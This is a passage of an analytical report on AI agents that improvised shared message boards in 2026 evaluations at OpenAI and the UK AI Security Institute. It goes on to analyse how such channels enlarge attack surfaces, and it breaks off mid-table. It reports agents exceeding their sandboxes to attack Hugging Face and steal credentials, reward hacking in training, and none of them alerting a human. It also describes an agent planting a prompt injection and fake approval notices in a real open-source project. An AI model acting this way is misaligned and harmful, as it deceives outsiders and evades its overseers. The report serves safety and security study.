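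Later agents used what earlier ones had left in Artifactory. On July 13, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrator credentials. On July 19, agents using a different internal model, in a separate evaluation, found key material and code that the earlier agents had stored in the cache. They used it to make themselves administrators, as the earlier agents had. METR also saw signs that a later group of agents had rediscovered the board and adopted its signature scheme, but it did not investigate them.

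### What METR could and could not check

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and METR saw only one transcript from before July 6. The history of the earlier board, from the first file in April to the outage in July, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and whether agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

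OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase much of the rest. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected how it handled drafting, editing and redactions.

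The most serious limitation is probably how much of the reading METR left to AI. METR used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analyst did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code with a deliberately misleading description. METR saw no sign that the analysts were lying, but says it might not have noticed if they were.

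These problems affect some findings more than others. The message counts come from a copy of the board that OpenAI made on July 20. Agents had obtained administrator access by then and could have deleted or altered entries, but METR found no case in which an agent succeeded. METR also searched the transcripts to find out who wrote 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, so few of the agents on the board can be missing from its data. Its estimates of how many agents joined the attack, and especially of what they hoped to gain, depend on the AI analysts' judgment.

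*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) ran 70 agents based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. One line of the configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule told the agents not to use it. In comparison runs, the same line listed a read-only package mirror instead, although the board was still running. Listing the board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it, so agents do not need OpenAI's research model or its training to join a board they come across. The experiment does not show that they would build one, because the researchers supplied a working board.

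### The GitHub accounts at the AI Security Institute

Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July evaluation had open access to the internet, so they did not need to repurpose a cache. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, after switching off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

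One of the Mythos 5 agents created the GitHub messages and accounts that later agents found and used. It offered to collaborate, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how the agent also deliberately published the login details for its own GitHub account so that others taking the same test could use it.

This case was much smaller than the board at OpenAI, but it also let later agents start with access that an earlier one had obtained. It was more exposed, because these login details were on a public website, while OpenAI's agents posted stolen credentials inside a company network. Anyone who found the login details could have used them to leave instructions for the next agent to follow.

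Agents at AISI also wrote messages meant to mislead other people's agents. In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows that the agent hid a prompt injection for AI coding assistants in a bug report. It also posted a fake notice from a bot to tell the next AI agent that the change had been approved and was ready to merge.

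When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent used a second account to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm and, with GitHub's help, removed what the agents had left behind.

AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In the follow-up study *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. They also put eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios, which tested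 whether a model would attack outsiders through their software, as Mythos 5 had, but not whether it would share accounts with other agents. AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Other companies' agents also reached systems outside their tests in 2026. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, which involved Claude models in cybersecurity exercises run by third parties. The agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but *AI Safety* (2026) explains that a configuration error had left the test machines online. According to DHInsights, Meta reported in early August that a model under test had broken into another company's systems.

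DHInsights classifies Meta's case as a containment failure, and the error in Anthropic's tests was also a containment failure. Breaking out of a test gives an agent more places to leave something that another agent might find, like the public datasets on Hugging Face and the accounts on GitHub, though it does not by itself connect the agent to others.

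## Why agents open and join channels nobody gave them

Only a small minority of the agents in OpenAI's July evaluations used the message board. OpenAI attributes their behavior to unsolvable tasks, persistence, habits learned in training, and notes left by earlier agents. Most of its evidence comes from reviewing old records, which can show that two things happened together but rarely whether one caused the other. Two research groups have since run controlled experiments that test parts of the explanation.

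### Tasks that no model had solved

Some of the bugs that ExploitGym requires agents to use are useless for breaking in. The agent that started the July board worked out that its target program discarded the output of the faulty code, so the bug could never lead to the flag. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible in this way. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

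According to METR, hopeless tasks lead agents to a package cache because the tasks involve real software. A stuck agent often thinks of downloading another version or looking for instructions online. Both ideas lead it to try to misuse the package repository, which in turn leads it to the board.

The 93% figure is only a correlation. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to come across the board. Getting an unsolved task is also not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over just 20,000 agents, about 4,400 of them got an unsolved one, more than three times the roughly 1,200 that used the board.

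Agents may open or join channels even when they could finish the task without doing so. Errors in some of the prompts in AISI's July evaluation led agents to believe, wrongly, that they had to go beyond the task's limits to succeed. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI reports this about unsanctioned actions as a whole, which included offers to collaborate on GitHub, and not about those offers specifically.

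In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave short arithmetic problems to four agents in each run. Each agent could save notes in a store that the prompt described as part of its own workspace. Two of the agents each had one of the two numbers needed for a joint answer, so neither could finish alone, and nothing told them that other agents existed. In all 50 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's saved result. This happened in none of the 100 runs with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agents on both models faced the same obstacle, so the difference in behavior must come from the models.

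### Persistence, or just more time

OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually take part in the board, as OpenAI's chart of participation by reasoning effort illustrates. This is somewhat better evidence than the 93% figure because OpenAI, not the agents, set the limits.

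But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to find the board by accident. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of noticing it each hour. About 3% of agents will have found it after three hours, and just over half after three days, even if none of them has become more determined.

Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling agents to check again can matter more than telling them to persist. The prompt told agents to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed only the second instruction, GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's entries in 1 run out of 50 instead of all 50. A second version of the experiment, built by another researcher from a written description, gave the same result. The agents checked the store once at the start, found it empty and did not look again after the others had written to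 it.

Comparing OpenAI's two models does not isolate the effect of persistence either. METR estimates that the internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but that share depends partly on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it trained the model for both persistence and collaboration between agents. If the research model did join more readily, either kind of training could be the reason.

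### What training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually applies to the whole attempt, so if an agent leaves a note, gets a missing file in return and completes its task, training reinforces leaving the note along with everything else the agent did.

OpenAI found that, in rare cases during the training of several models, agents used improvised channels even when the approved collaboration tool was switched off, and that training then reinforced the habit. In a made-up example based on what OpenAI saw, an agent puts its answer to one test question, and a request for the answer to another, into a web address on a shared index page. OpenAI believes the behavior began as a generalization from practice with the approved tool, where working with other agents helps.

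Training also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by themselves. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp through a website that offered no way to set one. It took control of its own machine and changed the clock. Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets its score in a way they did not intend. OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that both cheating and probing beyond permitted limits became more common during training that contributed to the research model.

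The trend for communication is less clear. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, while more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. If agents had simply learned from rewards to open channels, the overall rate should have risen too. They may instead have learned to do more with the channels they opened. But the model was also becoming more capable in general, and from May it could find working boards during training. OpenAI does not describe a comparison run without the collaboration tool, which would directly test its explanation.

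OpenAI's tool cannot explain the GitHub offers at AISI, because those came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic may have trained its model on something similar, in which case a more general version of the explanation would hold.

### Notes that give other agents away

OpenAI's agents had learned from leftover notes and visible package downloads that they were not alone. Knowing this is the cause with the best experimental support.

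In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) ran groups of five agents using the same model. Each agent predicted the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of measurements, and its score depended only on its own predictions. In one version, the agents could write to a shared folder that their instructions never mentioned. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. In other runs, the researchers left a note there from a fictitious "Agent 006", asking for data and offering to compare functions. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra then wrote messages in every run that allowed four or eight measurements per function.

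Other models reacted differently to the same note. Of 150 agents running GPT-6 Luna, 149 came across it and none wrote a message. Some agents running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their assignment or might be untrustworthy. A note can therefore bring agents into a channel, but whether it does depends on the model.

The experiment explains joining better than opening, since the researchers wrote the first note themselves. Agent 006 also asked for a reply, whereas a list of downloaded packages contains no such request. Abrahamsson and colleagues come closer to explaining how a channel begins. Their agents saved results for their own later use, and other agents found them. Once an entry was visible to another agent, some agent read it in 493 of 501 runs. When the researchers gave each agent a private store with an identical interface, the number of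 runs in which both partners reached the joint answer fell from 49 out of 50 to none, and from 47 to none in the second version. The agents usually named their entries after the missing quantities in the task, which gave other agents a strong hint, so an entry with an obscure name might have gone unread.

Agents have plenty of places to leave such notes. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined 14 deployment cases in public code repositories and found that agents with separate tasks and conversations could still share a network, an account or a workspace. The audit did not measure how often agents use these opportunities. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points out that if many agents independently find the same opening, similar instructions, similar training or the same available tools would explain this as well as a shared disposition would.

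After the first exchange, how much agents post seems to depend mostly on whether the other agents have anything useful to offer. In another version of their experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues told agents that a message board existed but did not ask them to use it, and varied how many functions the agents had in common. With sixteen measurements per function, groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents posted about the same number of messages before reading one from a peer, 3.4 per run if they shared no functions and 3.6 if they shared all of them. After reading one, they posted 7.7 per run if they shared no functions and 31.8 if they shared all of them.

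The effect of need was less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra and Fable posted more when they had few measurements of their own, but Sol and Astra posted most when they had a moderate number. With very few measurements, Sol and Astra agents tended to ask for general advice and rarely noticed that they shared tasks. The ExploitGym agents also had different tasks, but hundreds of them were trying to learn how the same scorer worked, so one agent's discovery was useful to nearly all of them.

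### Joining an attack they knew was out of scope

Many of the agents on the board wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise.

To find out why they joined anyway, METR had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on July 11. An agent could have several reasons:

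| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
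| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Few had a clear idea of how Hugging Face would help. JAN183411, one of the coordinators, thought it might find other agents' logs for its task and that these could be useful even if all those agents had failed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

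Only 21 of the 100 gave helping others as a reason, but METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", and the agents' behavior on the board provides more evidence of it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Many of them already had little chance of passing. One had already seen its flag and expected to be disqualified, so it decided to end its run early for an experiment because its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first thought of leaving programs behind to report on the scorer deleted its own program when its turn came, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

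METR reports that one agent refused to take part. It reasoned that another agent probably controlled a certain Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets, perhaps to reach hidden records. It decided to stay away from what it called malicious activity. A second agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either, but it kept using stolen credentials.

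No agent alerted a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to reach anyone, and others reported the problem to the message board instead.

METR did not have time to check the labels in the table closely, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what drove its choice. The sample also contains only agents that joined. Nearly all of them were interested in the scorer, but so were many agents on the board long before the attack, which means interest alone cannot explain who joined. The natural comparison would be with the agents that had been on the board for hours and did not join. There were at most about fifty of these, so people could read a good part of what they wrote.

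### An experiment that could separate the causes

The July records don't show how much each of these causes contributed, because the causes occurred together. The agents with hopeless tasks also ran for longer, most of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model, and the board they found was already full of messages.

Researchers could vary each of these independently. They would need two versions of every task, identical except that the bug is usable in only one. Agents would get either a short or a long limit on their reasoning. The cache would start out empty, contain only another agent's downloads, or contain a request for help. The researchers would also compare copies of a model saved before and after it practiced with a collaboration tool. To separate determination from exposure, they could show every agent the cache's contents at the same step and only then vary how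 long it could continue.

That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or 1,200 runs at 50 runs each. This would probably be enough to study why agents join a channel, but not why they open one, which may be far rarer. If no agent writes a first note in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 out of 20,000 agents. For the same reason, the fact that no agent used Eichhorn and colleagues' empty folder does not show that none would in an evaluation the size of OpenAI's.

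Outsiders would need OpenAI's help to test the effect of training, since they do not have copies of its models from different stages of training. METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either.

### Rare accident or general tendency

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. It also says its products have safeguards these evaluations lacked. In its own case, AISI saw only a small number of events under very specific conditions, and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

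Several researchers told METR that the models involved had shown a general tendency since at least May 2026 to create and use several kinds of improvised message boards. METR reports this but did not test it, because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded the question of a wider pattern. It notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

OpenAI's description is hard to reconcile with the rest of its report. The company is trying to build long-running agents. It also says that faults in its systems, combined with the scale of its training, make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, so agents will keep encountering tasks that can't be. The messages between agents were part of the behavior that needs explaining, and it makes little sense to treat them as an unlucky coincidence.

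The behavior can also be rare in individual agents but common in large deployments. If one agent in 10,000 opens a channel, an evaluation with 30,000 agents has a 95% chance of producing at least one. Eichhorn and colleagues' results suggest that many recent models would join such a channel if they found it. When they announced a message board without asking anyone to use it, models from all five companies they tested posted on it, although Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 did not. More capable models tended to post more. The evidence that models tend to join channels is therefore fairly good, at least for capable models with something to gain, but the evidence that they tend to open them still comes mostly from a few incidents and OpenAI's findings in its training records.

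Ajeya Cotra, an investigator on METR's report, is more worried about how far the agents went than about how often this happens. Writing in a personal capacity, she called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Six months earlier, a typical reward hack was a single agent editing tests or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs, which Cotra considers more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. In late August 2026, she expected that within about six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

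OpenAI's argument about rarity does not rebut this, because one such operation could be enough. But Cotra extrapolates from a single jump, and no agreed scale runs from cheating on a test to taking over a company. Her scenario also requires agents to hide from people. The July agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer, but in its searches METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans. Cotra replies that they could easily have done so if they had needed to fool people.

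## How new channels enlarge and move the attack surface

The office review depended on there being no channel from the coding agent's sandbox toward the customer records. Drawing the interaction graph shows how easily such a channel can appear and how much changes when it does.

### Drawing the office

A graph of the system has five points, one for each of the three agents, one for the shared folder and one for the package mirror. An arrow runs from an agent to a medium if the agent can leave a trace there, and from a medium to an agent if the agent can observe what is in it. An arrow from one agent to another is a direct link. The manager's design has four arrows, because the mail agent and the database agent can each send to the other, the mail agent writes to the folder, and the coding agent reads from it. The mirror has no arrows yet, because the reviewers treated it only as a software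 supplier.

We can find everything the mail agent can reach by following the arrows from its point, then the arrows from each point reached, until no new points turn up. The mail agent reaches both other agents. The database agent also reaches both, because what it tells the mail agent can affect the bug reports that the coding agent reads. The coding agent reaches neither of the others. Information can therefore travel from the first agent to the second in four of the 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs.

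Now suppose that agents in each sandbox can see what the other sandbox has requested from the mirror. The database agent can then reach the coding agent through the mirror, but this adds no new pair because it could already do so through the mail agent and the folder. The coding agent can now reach the database agent for the first time, and through it the mail agent, so all six pairs are open.

Strangers' emails could already influence the database agent, but nothing in the code repository could. Now a freelance programmer's comment in the website's code might mislead the coding agent into leaving something on the mirror that the database agent acts on.

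A path in the graph shows only that influence is possible. For example, the database agent may change what the mail agent tells customers without changing the mail agent's bug reports. If the graph is complete, however, the absence of a path rules out influence. Security teams rely on absent paths, so omitting a real arrow does more harm than including an unnecessary one.

### How the number of pairs grows

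If n agents can all read from and write to one shared medium, the administrator has granted 2n access rights. Each agent can then send messages to the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) sender-receiver pairs.

| Agents | Access rights | Ordered pairs that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 100 | 200 | 9,900 |
| 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,438,800 |

Adding an agent to a group of n takes two new access rights but creates 2n new ordered pairs of agents. The eleventh agent adds 20 pairs, and the 1,201st adds 2,400. An administrator who approves access one agent at a time sees a request for two rights each time, however many pairs it adds.

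Most of these pairs will never exchange anything. The agents on OpenAI's July message board addressed 24,778 messages to particular agents. Even if each message had passed between a different pair, they would have used less than 2% of the 1,438,800 pairs. The total still matters for security because an attacker needs only one useful route and can choose among all of them.

A link between two groups can add many pairs of agents in which the first can reach the second. Two groups of 50 agents, each sharing its own medium, have 50 × 49 = 2,450 such pairs each, or 4,900 in total. Suppose one agent in the first group starts writing to a file that one agent in the second group reads. Everyone in the first group can reach the writer, and the reader can reach everyone in the second group, so this one-way link adds 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. A link in the other direction would add another 2,500 and let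 all 100 agents reach one another.

A second link in the same direction would add no reachable pairs, so removing only one of the two would not change which agents can reach which. An engineer also can't judge a link's importance by inspecting the link alone, because the same file would add only one reachable pair if it joined two otherwise isolated agents. For the same reason, dividing agents into small cells limits the damage a stray link can do.

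### Live and stored messages

These counts assume that every arrow is always available, but a live connection exists only while both sides are running. Suppose agent B talks to agent C at nine, and agent A talks to B at ten. The graph contains a path from A through B to C, but nothing A told B at ten can have influenced what B told C at nine.

Network scientists call a path time-respecting if its contacts follow one another in time, as *Temporal Networks* (2011) explains. According to *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021), reachability through live contacts is not transitive, so A may reach B and B may reach C without A reaching C. A claim that one agent can reach another must therefore specify a time window.

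Some paths through a network are unusable because their contacts happen in the wrong order, but a network with few contacts at any moment can still connect most of its members eventually. *Modern temporal network theory* (2015) reports on a collection of recorded networks where, starting from early in the recording, 30–100% of ordered pairs were linked by a path whose contacts happened in the right order. A snapshot of which agents are talking now can therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

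An agent can read a stored message after the agent that wrote it has stopped running, as long as the message has been kept. Suppose 1,200 agents run one after another. With only live connections, none of them can communicate. With a medium that keeps everything, each agent can reach all the later ones, which makes 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 writer-reader pairs. If all the agents ran at once, each could reach every other, which doubles the number to 1,438,800. OpenAI's July agents overlapped partly, so their number lies between these two figures if each could use the board for as long as it ran.

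The number of pairs that can communicate also depends on how long the medium keeps messages. If 200 of those agents ran each day for six days and the operator emptied the medium every night, only agents from the same day could communicate. That would leave 6 × (200 × 199 ÷ 2) = 119,400 pairs.

Each agent in the arithmetic experiment could write to the shared store and read from it, but some never found one another's results because they read it too early.

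Storage can also carry information to an agent across a memory reset. METR notes that a container reset would return the memory of one of OpenAI's agents to an earlier state but leave its messages on the board. The agent could then read its own notes without remembering that it wrote them.

The key material that agents reused on July 19 had been in parts of the cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. According to OpenAI, the agents could use it to make new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so they did not have to keep a program running on the server. Inspecting active connections on July 18 would not have revealed this route.

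### Permissions that add up

Suppose the office adds a fourth agent to track competitors' prices. It can browse the web and post on public forums, but it cannot open the customer records. The database agent can read every record, but its sandbox cannot send traffic to the internet. Neither agent alone can leak the records, but both install packages from the same mirror.

One month the database agent's charting script keeps crashing, so the agent saves a half-processed customer table on the mirror to finish later. The price agent, stuck on a different error, finds the file, mistakes it for sample data and posts it on a forum with a request for help. The records are now public, although neither agent meant any harm. An attacker could cause the same leak by planting a prompt injection on a competitor's web page that tells the price agent to search the mirror.

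The office already had one such pair, since the mail agent can ask about orders and write to any address. The manager knows about that link and could restrict it, for example to one order per question, but the route through the mirror bypasses any restriction on that link.

If the records and the public internet are separate points in the graph, this leak appears as an ordinary path from one to the other. Other harms need two permissions at once. For example, a company might require one account to enter a payment and a different account to approve it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called this separation of privilege in a 1975 paper on computer protection, which the lecture slides *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduce. When two separate parties hold the permissions, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection. But if those parties are agents and one can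 persuade the other, a single deception may be enough.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with rules that take effect only when several conditions hold together. Write u₁ for the ability to enter a payment, u₂ for the ability to approve one and f for a fraudulent transfer. The rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}. The closure of a set of abilities, cl, is everything that follows from applying the rules until nothing new appears:

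- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent passes a safety check alone, but the two fail it together. A graph in which each arrow starts from a single ability cannot show that the failure requires a combination of abilities unless someone adds an artificial node for that combination.

Engineers can use the interaction graph to find which agents can all reach one another, then compute the closure to see what those agents could do with their permissions pooled. Spera's algorithm for this is fast, and one calculation on the whole group's permissions gives the worst case, so they don't have to test every possible coalition. Identifying the smallest dangerous combinations is much harder. Spera proves that checking whether a given set is one of them is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

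Rules with several conditions are common in practice. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use. In these runs, one step of an ordinary task needed the results of several others, so the figure does not measure how often agents could combine permissions to cause harm. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

In the July attack, agents with stolen access to Hugging Face's production systems copied stored secrets to a public location on July 12, and agents in separate evaluations later downloaded and decrypted them. OpenAI concluded that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into routes that someone assessing each weakness separately may miss.

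### More ways in, longer routes and pooled permissions

A new channel can add entry points to the attack surface. Once the coding agent starts reading the mirror's list of files, anyone who can write to that list can send text to the agent, even though its tools and permissions haven't changed. A medium that many agents read is an entry point to all of them, so an outsider who gained write access to OpenAI's board could have reached about 1,200 agents with a single message.

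A channel can also lengthen the routes that start at existing entry points. The freelancer's comment enters the office through the repository, which the review already listed, but its effects can now reach the database agent through the coding agent. The manager might have accepted some risk from the repository on the assumption that a misled coding agent could damage only the website, where a person checks its changes. The database agent now needs protection from the coding agent as well, so the place where the manager has to stop an attack has moved.

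Longer routes also hide where something came from. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, points out that even when every exchange along a route is valid, a summary or delegation can drop information that a later decision needs. The database agent would see a file on the company's own mirror, with nothing connecting it to a freelancer.

One of OpenAI's agents came close to using such a route to run its own code on other machines. Starting on July 9, it exploited a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory stored container images, which are packaged environments for running programs. The flaw let the agent store an image it controlled under a trusted image's name. The agent's image came from an account on an outside storage service. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version from an approved internal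 server. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

Pooled permissions can cause a leak without an attacker or a new way in from outside. The office leaked its records because the price agent and the database agent combined permissions that were harmless separately. A reviewer who looks only for new entry points would miss this, since both agents had their permissions from the start.

More connections do not always make a system less safe, as Yang and colleagues also note. On OpenAI's board, one agent used a veto to stop what it called social engineering, but nothing enforced such vetoes, so an operator could hardly rely on them.

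### Why a design review stops limiting exposure

These calculations support a general argument against relying on a review that a team carries out before agents start running:

1. The review limits a system's exposure by listing its channels and tracing what an attacker could do through them.
2. That limit holds only while the list includes every channel the agents use.
3. Agents can start using unlisted channels after the review.
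4. So once the agents are running, the review no longer limits exposure.

The second premise requires a complete list of channels because a list that leaves out 1% of them can miss a much larger share of the open pairs. A reviewer who missed one link between the two groups of 50 would have missed 2,500 of the 7,400 open pairs, or about a third.

OpenAI and AISI provide direct evidence for the third premise, since their agents communicated through services that operators had approved for other work. Steinder and Franke argue that the communication graph is not known at design time, and that nobody can declare all of an agent's permissions at deployment if it discovers and uses new interfaces as its task requires. Research may understate the problem because, as Yang and colleagues observe, many experiments keep the agents and their connections fixed for a whole run. Agents in real use can create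 other agents, redirect messages and pass on authority while they work.

People also add connections after a review, and OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap in a production environment. Agents can open such gaps faster, and without anyone submitting a change that would prompt a new review.

The weakest premise is the first, that reviewers list only the channels a system is supposed to have. They could instead list everything the agents can write to or read from. A reviewer who drew arrows based on access would have found the route from the coding agent through the mirror to the database agent before either had started work. OpenAI's reviewers could have found the package cache route the same way, because agents needed only their installation permissions to write there. The argument therefore works against reviews of intended channels, but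 it doesn't show that a review of possible channels would fail.

### Default-deny isolation

Someone who trusts isolation could accept that agents are inventive and still argue that it doesn't matter. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses every access that no rule permits. If the operator follows this principle, the set of permitted connections is fixed. Agents may leave some connections unused or use them in surprising ways, but they cannot add any. Reviewing those connections then limits exposure whatever the agents do, so nobody has to predict their behavior.

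The principle also makes mistakes easier to find. When an administrator forgets to permit something, a program stops working and somebody complains, whereas unwanted access that nobody remembered to prohibit may go unnoticed for years.

Agents need services to do their work, and those services are often shared. OpenAI's sandboxes were meant to have no direct internet access, but the company later concluded that this restriction "proved insufficient" because shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links can provide indirect paths out.

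Besides the package cache, OpenAI ran a service called WebCache, which gave some research agents access to web content under central controls. On May 26, agents with access to WebCache set up a relay on Hugging Face's servers, using Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed. Within minutes they had sent a Google search through the relay. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack.

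Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated the problem. Shostack + Friends' blog post *Star Wars and Least Common Mechanism* (2005) quotes their advice to minimize what users share, because every shared mechanism "represents a potential information path between users". A default-deny review that follows this advice has to treat each shared service as a channel among all the agents that use it. For 1,200 agents with one package cache, the review would conclude that any agent can reach any other agent and everything the cache can reach. That conclusion would have been correct, but it gives reviewers little idea of where to look first.

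An operator can improve on this by giving each agent its own copy of the packages and no way to change anything that another agent reads. This removes all n(n − 1) pairs, but the isolation then depends on the software that enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that flaws in design and implementation open paths around the intended limits, and that normal use doesn't reveal these flaws because normal users don't try improper paths. Agents with hard tasks do try them, and OpenAI's agents found at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory between late June and mid-July.

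Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July incident is weak evidence for that prediction, because OpenAI had left a shared, writable service in place after agents had already misused it. A failure through that known gap reveals little about how well-built isolation would hold up.

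Default-deny isolation can therefore restore the limit that is lost according to the argument, but only if reviewers count every shared service as a channel and the enforcing software has no flaw that the agents can find. Engineers can check the first condition with a graph. They can gather evidence for the second by attacking their own system, but a failed attack does not show that a more capable agent would also fail.

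### Whether this is a new kind of problem

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that multi-agent security should be its own field because it deals with a problem "structurally different from anything preceding it". Their main reason is that safety is non-compositional, meaning agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They add that an overseer who reads every message may still be unable to tell coordination from harmless conversation. Cryptographers have long studied how parties who distrust one another can work together, but their threat models do not cover autonomous agents talking in ordinary language.

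*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) supports part of this argument. It treats coordination failures as properties of the interaction graph, so strengthening each agent separately cannot prevent them. The office leak fits this description well, since neither agent had a fault to repair.

Nguyen and colleagues likewise describe the security surface of these systems as "behavioral and emergent rather than structural and bounded". But their catalogue of 193 threats is poor evidence that these threats are new, because they produced it with the help of an AI model and prompted the model to explain why each threat differed from those facing single AI systems. A model with those instructions will supply differences whether or not they are important.

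In its technical report, OpenAI takes a more conservative view of attacks by groups of agents. It says that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. It also calls the incident a critical shift in the security landscape. These statements are compatible because attackers can become faster and more numerous while the weaknesses they exploit stay the same.

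History supports OpenAI's position on non-compositionality, the fact that safe agents can form an unsafe system. By the mid-1990s, computer scientists knew that, for many confidentiality properties, connecting two systems that each have the property can produce a system that lacks it. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied how privileges combine for decades, and claims novelty only for applying the mathematics to AI agents. So non-compositionality does not by itself make the problem new.

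Yang and colleagues offer a more useful test, which is to remove the connection between the agents and see what happens to the harm. They call an effect inherited if it stays much the same, amplified if it becomes smaller or less likely, and composition-induced if it disappears. A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a relation between agents, so it has no meaning for one agent alone. Events from July seem to fit all four categories:

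| Event | Without the message board | Category |
|---|---|---|
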